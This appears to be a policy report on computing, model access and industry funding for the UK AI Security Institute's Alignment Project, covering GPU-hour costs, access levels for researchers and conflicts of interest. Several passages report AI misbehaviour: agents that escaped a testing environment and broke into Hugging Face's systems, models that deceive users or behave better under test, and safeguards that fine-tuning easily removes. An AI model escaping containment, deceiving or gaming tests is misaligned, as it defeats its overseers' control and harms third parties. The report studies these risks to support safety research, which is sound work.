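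AISI also offered dedicated hardware to projects that needed it for security or safety, as long as the request was proportionate. Customers of an ordinary cloud service may share the same physical machines. A team might want its own machines if it had removed a model's safeguards and was worried about theft, or if it was testing an AI agent that might try to reach other systems. The concern about agents is more pressing than it was in 2025. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* noted in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by their agents.

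Dedicated machines are expensive because someone pays for them even when they are idle. At £3 per GPU-hour, reserving eight GPUs for six months would cost about £105,000, however much the team used them. AISI hasn't said how many projects asked for dedicated hardware or received it.

In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 in cloud credits per project. Applicants could name a preferred provider from an approved group, but they had only a week to apply, and universities were not eligible. According to DSIT, the government also plans to add a cloud service to AIRR, which may eventually give academics a similar choice of providers.

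On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing that it valued at $250 million over five years. Even at $1.50 to the pound, that is about £33 million a year, more than six times AWS's entire offer. Most of it will go to the wider UK community of AI safety and security researchers, with a portion for two research labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, and for Imperial College London. Nvidia will supply the computing through cloud companies based in the UK and has reserved it for research on agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own. It may therefore do little for mathematicians and economists working on alignment, or for teams like Geodesic that study how models learn. It is not yet clear how researchers will apply or whether AISI will help choose them.

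### Cash for computing

Paying for computing from the grant is the most flexible option. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, researchers can claim for cloud computing that is essential to the project. They choose the provider and the type of processor, and can change both if they find a better offer. AISI also told applicants that a larger budget would not hurt their chances if they could justify it, so they had no reason to leave out computing costs.

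The main drawback is that the Alignment Project, like the Challenge Fund, normally pays in arrears. A team that spends £83,000 on cloud computing over 145 days will run up bills of about £17,000 a month before AISI pays. A large university can cover those bills, but a small charity may not be able to.

AISI also does not fund contingency costs (money set aside for unexpected expenses). This makes AI experiments harder to budget for, because training runs often crash or have to start again after somebody finds a mistake in the data. A researcher who expects to repeat a fifth of her runs can't add a general reserve of 20%, so she should include the repeats in her plan and justify them.

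Buying processors is possible but seldom attractive. AISI funds minor equipment that the team uses mainly for the project, but deducts its resale value. For example, if a £30,000 server would still be worth £18,000 when the project ends, the grant covers only £12,000. Large purchases may count as long-term capital spending, which AISI does not fund.

### What the AWS credits would buy

If AISI divided the full £5 million equally among the Alignment Project's 60 or so projects, each would receive about £83,000. At an illustrative price of £3 per GPU-hour, that buys roughly 27,800 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs continuously for 145 days.

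At £2 per GPU-hour, the same credits would run eight processors for 217 days, and at £6 for only 72. No single market price can replace the £3 because cloud companies' charges vary with the chip, the location and how long the customer commits for. The cost of Isambard-AI gives a rough lower limit. Its £225 million, spread over five years of continuous use, comes to about 94p per GPU-hour, before any running costs that sum doesn't cover. A commercial provider also has to make a profit and pay for machines that nobody is renting, so £3 is a reasonable figure, though still an assumption.

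An equal division is unrealistic too. If only half the projects needed credits, each of those would receive about £167,000, or 55,600 GPU-hours.

The table compares the £83,000 share with public allocations and with projects that have used Isambard-AI. The early average comes from TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025), which reported that almost 60 projects used a total of around 100,000 GPU-hours in the first half of 2025.

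| Project or allocation | GPU-hours | Cost at £3 per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a weather model to map UK air pollution | 384 | £1,150 | University of Bristol |
| Average early project on Isambard-AI | About 1,700 | £5,000 | TechFinitive |
| Gateway award | 10,000 | £30,000 | UKRI |
| **Equal share of the AWS credits** | **27,800** | **£83,000** | |
| Building over 600 financial forecasting models | 50,000 | £150,000 | University of Bristol |
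| Teaching AI to understand human movement | 180,000 | £540,000 | University of Bristol |
| Language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages | Over 500,000 | Over £1.5m | University of Bristol |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | £4.2m | UK government |

An equal share would be enough for the air pollution project more than 70 times over, but too small for the financial forecasting project. The government's phrase "beyond typical academic reach" is fair if the comparison is with the early users of Isambard-AI, who averaged 1,700 GPU-hours. It is less convincing if the comparison is with large public allocations, because the biggest open access award would give one team nearly as much computing as AWS offered to the whole Alignment Project.

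An equal share also falls into a gap between the public schemes. It is nearly twice the Gateway maximum of 15,000 GPU-hours, but not much more than half the open access minimum. The Rapid Access route offers 20,000 GPU-hours, according to BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, but only to small and medium-sized companies. Credits are therefore most useful to an academic team whose experiment needs more than Gateway offers but less than the open access minimum.

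The university doesn't say how many GPU-hours the Geodesic or backdoor studies took, so it is uncertain whether either would fit. A rough calculation shows what a similar experiment could involve. Training a model takes about six calculations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text):

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

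Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations. A GPU that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would take about 83 hours. If every model were this size, all 36 runs of the experiment described earlier would need about 3,000 GPU-hours, which would fit within a Gateway award.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on seven times as much text takes 49 times as much computing, or about 4,080 GPU-hours per run. An equal share of the AWS credits would pay for only six runs. The team could compare two kinds of training text and repeat each run three times, but it would have nothing left for failed runs. So £83,000 is plenty for careful experiments on small models. Critics can still question whether the results would hold for a model hundreds of times larger, and credits on this scale are too small to test that.

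### How computing support goes wrong

The most common failure is that researchers don't use their computing allocation in time. A Gateway user needs to run between four and five GPUs continuously for the full three months to use 10,000 GPU-hours. If she loses the first month to software problems, she needs almost seven for the remaining two. Recruitment can cause longer delays. Applicants to the Alignment Project said they could hardly hire a postdoctoral researcher within two weeks of signing an agreement, and AISI told them to build the time into their plans. The period for using the credits should begin when the researcher starts work. A project that has used less than a tenth of its allocation a third of the way through probably needs help, and AISI could check for this in its monthly calls with grant holders.

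Some teams will have processors but nobody who knows how to use them well. Splitting a training run across dozens of chips is a specialist job, and a mathematician who is new to alignment may never have done it. AISI lets grant holders pay an engineer's salary but not pay for staff training, because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. That rule makes sense for a six-month project but fits less well with the Alignment Project's aim of attracting people from other fields. Several small projects could share one engineer, which might produce more research than spending the same money on more computing credits.

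Delays are most serious for short projects. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly. Waiting a month for Gateway access would use up a quarter of a four-month project, and losing the lottery once could use up half. Researchers can avoid most of this delay by applying for computing before the grant begins, provided they already have an eligible job. If several grant holders ask for extensions because they are still waiting for processors, the funder has probably started the grants too early.

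Depending on one supplier is harder to avoid. A team that builds its experiment around Amazon's services may have to rewrite part of it when the AWS credits run out. Researchers using public machines face a similar risk. When UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on the Gateway route on 15 October 2026, new users in Cambridge moved from Intel chips to AMD ones. Code tuned for one company's chips often needs work before it runs well on another's. DSIT has promised to buy from a range of suppliers and make it easier to move work between machines. Using several suppliers protects the country if one fails or raises its prices, but it makes more work for individual researchers.

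AISI could reduce the risk by asking teams to use widely available software and to keep copies of their models and data outside the donor's cloud. It could also hold back some cash for projects that outlast their credits. For example, 10% of an £83,000 share would buy about 2,800 GPU-hours at £3 each, enough to repeat a small experiment if a reviewer asked for one more test.

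## Giving researchers access to AI models

A researcher with £83,000 in cloud credits can rent processors for months, but the credits don't let her study the inner workings of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. To run a model on rented machines, she needs its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the companies behind these three products don't release the weights of their best models. She can send such a model questions and read its answers, but anything more usually requires the company's help.

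### Five levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three types. With black-box access, testers ask the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets testers train the model further. A finer division is more useful for planning a research project.

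| Level of access | What the researcher gets | A question that needs at least this much access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The answers any customer would get | How often does the public version give dangerous advice? |
| Queries with more outputs or fewer restrictions | The probability of each word, the model's written reasoning, or a version without safeguards | Is the model unable to do a dangerous task, or does it only refuse? |
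| Fine-tuning through the company | Use of a copy that the company has trained further on her examples | How much extra training would undo the safeguards? |
| Internal activations | The numbers a model produces inside itself as it processes a text | Do lies and honest answers differ inside the model when they look alike on the page? |
| Weights | A complete copy to alter and keep | Does changing one part of the model stop it lying? |

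Extra outputs are especially useful for studying rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in every 10,000 tries. A researcher who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. At an illustrative 5p per query, that costs £1,500, and the company's limits on how quickly customers can send queries may slow her down. If the company also gave her the probability of every possible word, a single query would show how likely that answer is.

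Fine-tuning matters because companies train many of their safeguards into the model, and further training can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that this takes very little computing power. A researcher who can only query a model could conclude that it reliably refuses dangerous requests without discovering how easily someone could retrain it to comply.

Researchers can observe a model through its activations, but they generally need its weights to experiment on it. For example, they may find that a certain pattern appears in the activations whenever the model lies, but the pattern could be a side effect. With the weights, they can remove the part of the model that produces the pattern and see whether the lying stops.

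Researchers don't all use the standard labels the same way. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category called "outside-the-box", along with training data, source code and models without safeguards. A funder negotiating with a company should therefore list the outputs and tools its researchers need instead of asking for "grey-box access".

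### How much the deeper levels help

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from queries alone. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Queries show how a system would behave in practice, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

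The resources an auditor needs most seem to depend on what the audit is meant to find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, which they called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could use and how large it was. For estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different question.

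The third audit used probes to detect lies told by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Access to one layer of activations made a crucial difference, but access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, deeper access did not always help, though larger probes helped.

These results suggest that a researcher studying bias could do good work with API credits. Even the largest lie-detection test used only 3,000 queries per model, or £150 at 5p each. A researcher studying deception would gain more from one layer of activations than from a bigger query budget. This is a modest request because she would not need a copy of the whole model.

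The experiment is weaker evidence on whether computing power can replace access. Goyal and colleagues measured computing by the size of the probe, and the largest had about 200,000 parameters. Cloud credits would pay for far more than that. The experiment can't show what a team could learn by using thousands of GPU-hours to study a model's answers, and the researchers acknowledge that other audit methods might do better with the same resources.

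### Why companies hold back

Companies worry about misuse, theft and the loss of commercial secrets. A malicious tester could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyber-attack. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and someone who tests for several companies could carry one company's methods to another. People have used even ordinary queries to extract training data and build cheaper imitations of a model.

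The strongest argument against giving researchers model weights is the risk of theft. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security was too weak to keep a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a university department is unlikely to protect the weights any better.

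Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can let researchers study a model more deeply without giving anyone a copy of it. A researcher could send her analysis to the company's computers and receive the results without receiving the weights. The company could also give her a temporary account, record what she does and require a confidentiality agreement. Banks and drug companies already let outside inspectors see sensitive material under similar controls.

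This works well for researchers who need activations or fine-tuning, but not for those who need to alter the weights freely. It also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison officer and use standard terms, which could work well for a few professional testers, but supporting 60 grant holders, each with a different experiment, would be much harder. Some software for protecting a model while outsiders study it is also still slow or awkward to use.

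*The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect. But the ease of removing safeguards also supports the companies' case for caution, since a company cannot recall a model once it has released the weights.

### What AISI gets from the companies

The UK government has signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intentions that is voluntary and not legally binding, with each of the three main companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits Anthropic to continued research with AISI on what models can do and the security risks they pose. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions only a possible programme for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum has a clause on access to models.

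Google DeepMind made a clearer promise in December 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months, the company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". Its announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), said the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research, including work on how to monitor a model's written reasoning. AISI's account of the same research agreement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions data and ideas, but not models, in its summary of what will be shared.

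AISI has received more from OpenAI and Anthropic than their memoranda suggest. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave it test models without guardrails, unreleased safeguard prototypes and access to the company's internal monitoring models, according to the news site CyberScoop. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had provided systems at various stages of development. It also shared non-public configurations and data from its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

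AISI therefore has access well beyond ordinary queries, but none of these accounts mentions access to activations or weights. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that a lack of direct access to weights and training data had limited AISI's tests, though it gave no source. Time has also been limited, and Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

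This access also depends on companies' goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

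The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the UK's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, apparently counting from 24 September, when the press first reported the White House request. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at nearly six weeks even if AISI received the model on the day of the reversal. The Telegraph also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again, so the promise of priority access may not have protected AISI from the White House's request.

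### What AISI's grant holders get

No public document appears to say whether the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) grant holders can use any of this special access. None of the three memoranda mentions grant holders. AISI offers the Alignment Project's researchers cloud credits, API credits and advice, but it describes priority access to top models as something its own staff have. API credits pay for ordinary queries and any extra outputs or fine-tuning that a company already sells to its other customers.

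In its memorandum, Google DeepMind promises British scientists priority access to AI tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext. These tools are for research in fields like genetics and weather forecasting, and would not help a safety researcher find out whether Gemini deceives its users.

AISI could give researchers some of the benefits of access without sharing the models. A grant holder could write a test, an AISI scientist could run it on a restricted model, and AISI could return the results after checking them for sensitive details. The model's developer would have to agree, and AISI would need to find the staff time. The grant holder would have to accept results they couldn't fully inspect, which may be better than having none.

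### Company programmes for researchers

Researchers can also apply to the companies directly. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms, as of 19 September 2026, of ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing. Companies ran six of them. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program give credits, while other schemes provide seats, which are user accounts on a shared subscription. Several are for scientists who want to use AI in their work rather than study it. Credits and seats let researchers run more queries, but neither normally lets them see a model's internal workings.

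The companies and universities running these programmes were usually clear about who could apply but less clear about the terms after an award. For six of the ten programmes, they did not state how long access lasted. For five to seven, depending on how strictly the terms are read, they did not state who was liable for how the award was used. Lavinda relied on AI models to code the documents, and the two rounds of coding often differed on questions of interpretation but matched on the missing time limits.

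Lavinda also described her own experience at an American university. She had an award of 25 seats for her research group, but university policy required her to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Eighteen days after submitting a request, she had an automatic ticket number but no substantive reply. One case can't show how common such delays are, but 18 days is about 15% of a four-month project. AISI could ask applicants to complete any required IT consultation with their universities before a grant begins.

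### Protection for good-faith testing

Safety researchers often test a model's safeguards by sending it requests that look like abuse. The company may respond by closing the researcher's account, and she could lose any credits in it. She may also have broken the terms of service and fear legal action.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they tested a company's models in good faith, in the public interest and in line with established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would prevent the company from closing their accounts for that work. The most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept that discretion in their policies.

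The British government did not obtain either commitment in its three memoranda of 2025, so a researcher has to check each company's current terms, which the company can change during her project. AISI is in a good position to ask for more, since several AI companies already support the Alignment Project. It could ask any company that donates API credits to confirm in writing that it won't suspend a grant holder for carrying out the tests in her approved proposal. This would be a small concession for the company, because AISI would already have checked who she was and what she planned to do. The confirmation would make ordinary queries safer for her but would not give her deeper access.

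### Open-weight models as a substitute

With an open-weight model, a researcher has every level of access in the table and needs nobody's permission to test it. The gap between these models and the best closed ones, which used to be the main objection to them, is now fairly small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind, which is at the lower end of the range that the AI Security Institute measured on cyber tasks.

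The four-month lag between open and closed models may not matter much, because research takes so long. Suppose a team chooses the best open model at the start of a project, spends six months on experiments and waits three more for peer review. By publication, the model will be about 13 months behind the newest closed ones. If the team had used the best closed model, its results would still be nine months out of date.

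A downloaded model may behave differently from a closed model with similar test scores. Findings about safeguards are the least likely to carry over, because companies add classifiers and monitoring systems to their closed models that a downloaded model doesn't have. A tendency to deceive users or to behave better during tests may come from one company's training methods, which outsiders can't see. A lie detector built from one model's activations would need retraining for another model and might still miss kinds of lies missing from its training data.

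Findings about how training works in general should be more reliable, especially if they hold across several models. For example, the result of the backdoor study on Isambard-AI held for models of very different sizes. A company would still have to repeat the experiment on its own largest model to be sure. It makes sense for most grant holders to develop a method on open models and then use API credits to check what they can on a closed one.

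### How poor access shows in published research

One sign that researchers lack adequate access is that a paper draws conclusions about frontier models from experiments on much smaller or older ones. Goyal and colleagues had a good reason to use small models, since they needed to compare every level of access and know the correct answers. They trained more than 3,000 simple classifiers for two of their audits and used publicly available language models for the third. Their results are useful for planning, but one layer of activations may or may not be as helpful with a model like Claude Mythos. An assessor should ask whether a team chose a small model because it suited the question or because they could not get anything better.

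Other studies become impossible to repeat when a company withdraws the model they tested. A researcher might test a closed model in January and find it gone in September, when a reviewer requests one more experiment. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need stable access to older models for this reason. Without it, a researcher can still record the exact version and settings and keep every answer. Other people could then check her analysis, but they couldn't run new tests on the model. If she also repeated the main experiment on an open-weight model, they could test that model themselves.

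The hardest findings to assess are those that only the AI company involved can check. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Their conclusions may be right, but other researchers cannot repeat the work, even with more computing power.

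## Taking money and credits from AI companies

OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project and also builds some of the models that safety researchers most want to examine. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS support the project too. The companies' money lets the project support more research, but it also gives researchers a reason to worry about how the companies will react to their findings.

### How the £27 million came together

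Six new backers joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, and another £12 million brought its total funding to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

OpenAI is the only company known to have given a specific sum of money. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a grant of $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. Anthropic's contribution is less clear, because Transformer's July 2025 news report, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, named both Anthropic and AWS as sources of computing resources, but the UK government mentioned only the AWS credits.

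| Contributor | Type | Joined | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UKRI and ARIA | UK public bodies | July 2025 | No amounts |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Government institute and charity | July 2025 | C$1m from CIFAR |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government institute | February 2026 | No amount |
| AWS | Company | July 2025 | Up to £5m in cloud credits |
| Anthropic | Company | July 2025 | No amount; computing resources, according to Transformer |
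| OpenAI | Company | February 2026 | £5.6m grant |
| Microsoft | Company | February 2026 | No amount or form |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund | Philanthropic and private funders | July 2025 | No amounts |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic and private funders | February 2026 | No amounts |

OpenAI's grant is about 21% of the £27 million. If the total includes all of AWS's credits, the two companies supplied 39% between them. The other £6.4 million that arrived in February has no published breakdown. If Microsoft gave half of it, the three companies supplied just over half the fund. The share from companies could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half.

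Even the launch total was loosely defined. The government described it as "over £15 million", whereas Schmidt Sciences (2025), one of the backers, said the coalition planned to direct "up to $20 million", about the same amount.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs research funds for donors, is "supporting the grant's administration", according to OpenAI. It may hold the money and pay the researchers, or it may only handle the paperwork. AISI also lists it as a backer in its own right, but it is unclear whether it gave any of its own money. An intermediary can help keep researchers independent of the company funding them, provided the company can't tell it which projects to prefer.

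The 60 projects may not all be paid for from the same funds. CIFAR's money went to particular Canadian teams, and the AI Security Institute told applicants that each agreement would be between the university and "the funder(s)". At the average award of about £450,000, OpenAI's grant would cover 12 projects, but the February announcements did not identify which ones.

### Whether OpenAI influenced the selection

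OpenAI says its money does not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and only lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already vetted. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". In its answers to applicants, the institute said that "certain funders" might use additional scoring methods and that a Selection Board Panel would make the funding decisions.

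The dates largely explain the difference. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and AISI planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November. OpenAI announced its grant three months later and said experts had already reviewed the proposals. OpenAI's account of what it had done is consistent with the guidance, which set out what a funder was allowed to do.

OpenAI may still have influenced which projects were funded. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If OpenAI's money increased the number of winners, somebody had to choose the extra projects from those that would otherwise have missed out. AISI may have ranked the proposals and gone further down its list, in which case OpenAI had no say. But if OpenAI saw the remaining proposals and preferred some of them, it influenced the outcome even though the expert reviews were over. The announcements don't include a ranking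 or the date when OpenAI and AISI began discussing the grant.

OpenAI's wording doesn't quite rule out a company scoring applications. The existing process already gave funders that right, so a company could have scored them without changing the process. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so. AISI could settle the question by stating whether any company saw or scored individual proposals.

The scoring rule matters more for Anthropic and AWS, which joined before applications opened and could have used it from the start, though it isn't known whether they did. If AISI reuses the guidance for a later scheme, OpenAI and Microsoft will have the same opportunity.

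### An adviser on OpenAI's board

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the Alignment Project's seven advisers. Transformer identified him as a member of OpenAI's board in July 2025, more than six months before the company announced its grant to the project. The project's website and the DSIT press release announcing OpenAI's contribution list only his university post. Schmidt Sciences disclosed that Kolter held one of its grants but did not mention OpenAI.

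Official descriptions of the advisers' role vary. In 2025 the government said they guided the project, but by February 2026 DSIT said they led it. According to the project's website, they will guide its "direction and research focus". None of these descriptions includes a vote on proposals, which the application guidance leaves to AISI's reviewers, a panel and the funders. Kolter is therefore more likely to influence which subjects the project prioritises than which applicants win.

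His expertise is a good reason to want his advice, and his seat on the board is not evidence that he favoured OpenAI. Similarly, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) treats a conflict of interest among language technology researchers as a fact about their position, whether or not they act on it. AISI could easily deal with his conflict by listing the board seat beside the university post and publishing rules on when an adviser must step aside.

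### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best evidence on sponsors comes from medicine, where companies often pay for studies of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

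The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

Company-sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the treatment), so poor methods did not explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A reader who checked only the methods would probably have missed the bias, which could have come, for example, from the choice of question or from a generous summary of modest results.

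AISI's researchers have several funders, so trials with mixed funding are a closer comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the 303 trials funded only by companies and 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. Shared funding may have reduced the bias, but companies may also prefer to pay alone for trials of their most promising products.

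Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the results themselves. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without company funding. But 18 of 19 company-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that sponsored researchers' conclusions can be more favourable than their data.

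### What company funding does to AI research

There seems to be no equivalent study of whether company money changes the findings of AI safety research. Existing studies mostly measure attention and choice of subject.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It identified funders mainly from the papers' acknowledgements, so it probably missed some company funding. Large technology companies had funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers were also more likely to cite one another. None of this shows that the company-funded papers' findings suited the sponsors. The companies may have picked researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway.

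*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) offers better evidence on choice of subject. It found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that the published papers did not disclose most of these ties. Research with industry ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features, which would suit the companies because they control those features. But this association does not show that the ties changed what researchers studied, since researchers interested in other subjects may have been more willing to work with industry in the first place.

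AI companies also influence safety research through their own papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with six leading American universities. The companies' safety papers had an outsized share of the citations, and the study linked their influence to differences in which subjects were studied. Outside grants could partly balance this influence, but less so if the same companies help decide who receives them.

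### What applies to AISI's grants

The figures from medicine don't apply directly to the Alignment Project. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product stands to make money if the product works. A mathematician using an AISI grant to study game theory isn't testing a product, and OpenAI is only one of 16 backers, so we can't assume that her findings are 1.27 times as likely to favour OpenAI.

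The comparison is much closer if a grant holder tests a model made by one of her backers. Suppose she finds that the model deceives users in 8% of conversations. She could call this "a serious failure" or "a limited problem in some settings" without changing her data. An assessor should check both her methods and whether her summary matches her results.

Pressure over the choice of subject can affect every project because it begins before the research. All 60 projects could be honest and well designed but still leave out the questions that companies least want asked. Pooling the companies' money wouldn't solve this if several of them disliked the same question.

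### The case for taking the money

At £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects rather than 60. OpenAI's grant was also large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds. OpenAI's grant was more than 60% of that amount.

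Fairness is another argument for taking money from AI companies. They profit from models that may be dangerous, so they should help taxpayers pay for research on the dangers. A voluntary gift only partly meets this obligation, since the company decides how much to give and when to stop.

OpenAI itself argues that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research, especially theoretical work that doesn't fit their plans. It also wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. These are good reasons to fund outside research, but only if the researchers are free to disagree with OpenAI about which methods are promising.

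Company money may benefit the researchers too. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites earlier work that found industry-funded academics published more and could study more novel subjects. Productive academics may find it easier to attract company money, so the funding doesn't necessarily explain their success.

### The critics' case

The harshest critics compare technology companies with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) argued that large technology companies' funding of AI ethics research resembled the tobacco industry's earlier involvement in health research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cited the earlier paper's finding that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point taken these companies' money or worked for them. It also warned that an industry facing regulation has an interest in obscuring the evidence to delay action.

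The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, which calls alignment a problem of "unprecedented importance" and is paying for research on it. But a company can admit that AI is dangerous in general and still dislike a finding about its own product. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* also reports criticism that companies fund AI ethics research partly to improve their image. OpenAI's grant covered about a fifth of the fund's cost and associated the company with a respected government institute.

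Researchers may hold back criticism of AI companies without being asked to. A grant holder may hope for company money in the next round, a job for one of her students or more API credits, and none of these hopes would appear in her grant agreement. AISI also has reason to be tactful, because it relies on the same companies for voluntary access to their models.

Credits add a more practical kind of dependence, because it is hard to move an experiment from one company's model to another's.

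### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government accepted much larger company contributions for its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. In the government text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promises up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support. The two companies could supply two-thirds of the £300 million total. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but makes no financial commitment in the announcement.

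The researchers will have much less choice over how to use this support than they would with cash. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* describes the £200 million as credits for the companies' own AI models. An Alignment Project researcher could spend OpenAI's grant on salaries or, if her project required it, on testing a competitor's model, but a lab that receives model credits can't use them to pay a biologist.

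Credits may also cost the companies less than their face value. If OpenAI spends 40p to supply each £1 of credits, its £100 million contribution will cost it £40 million. The true figure is not public and will depend on the price of the credits and how busy OpenAI's computers are. The government also gave no end date for the credits, and £200 million would be less generous over ten years than over two.

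Credits do have one important advantage, which is that they come with access to models that cash alone might not buy. OpenAI has promised trusted access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has also promised trusted access. These models could help the lab detect outbreaks or develop vaccines sooner. The lab will also have at least two suppliers, so it will have an alternative if one changes its terms.

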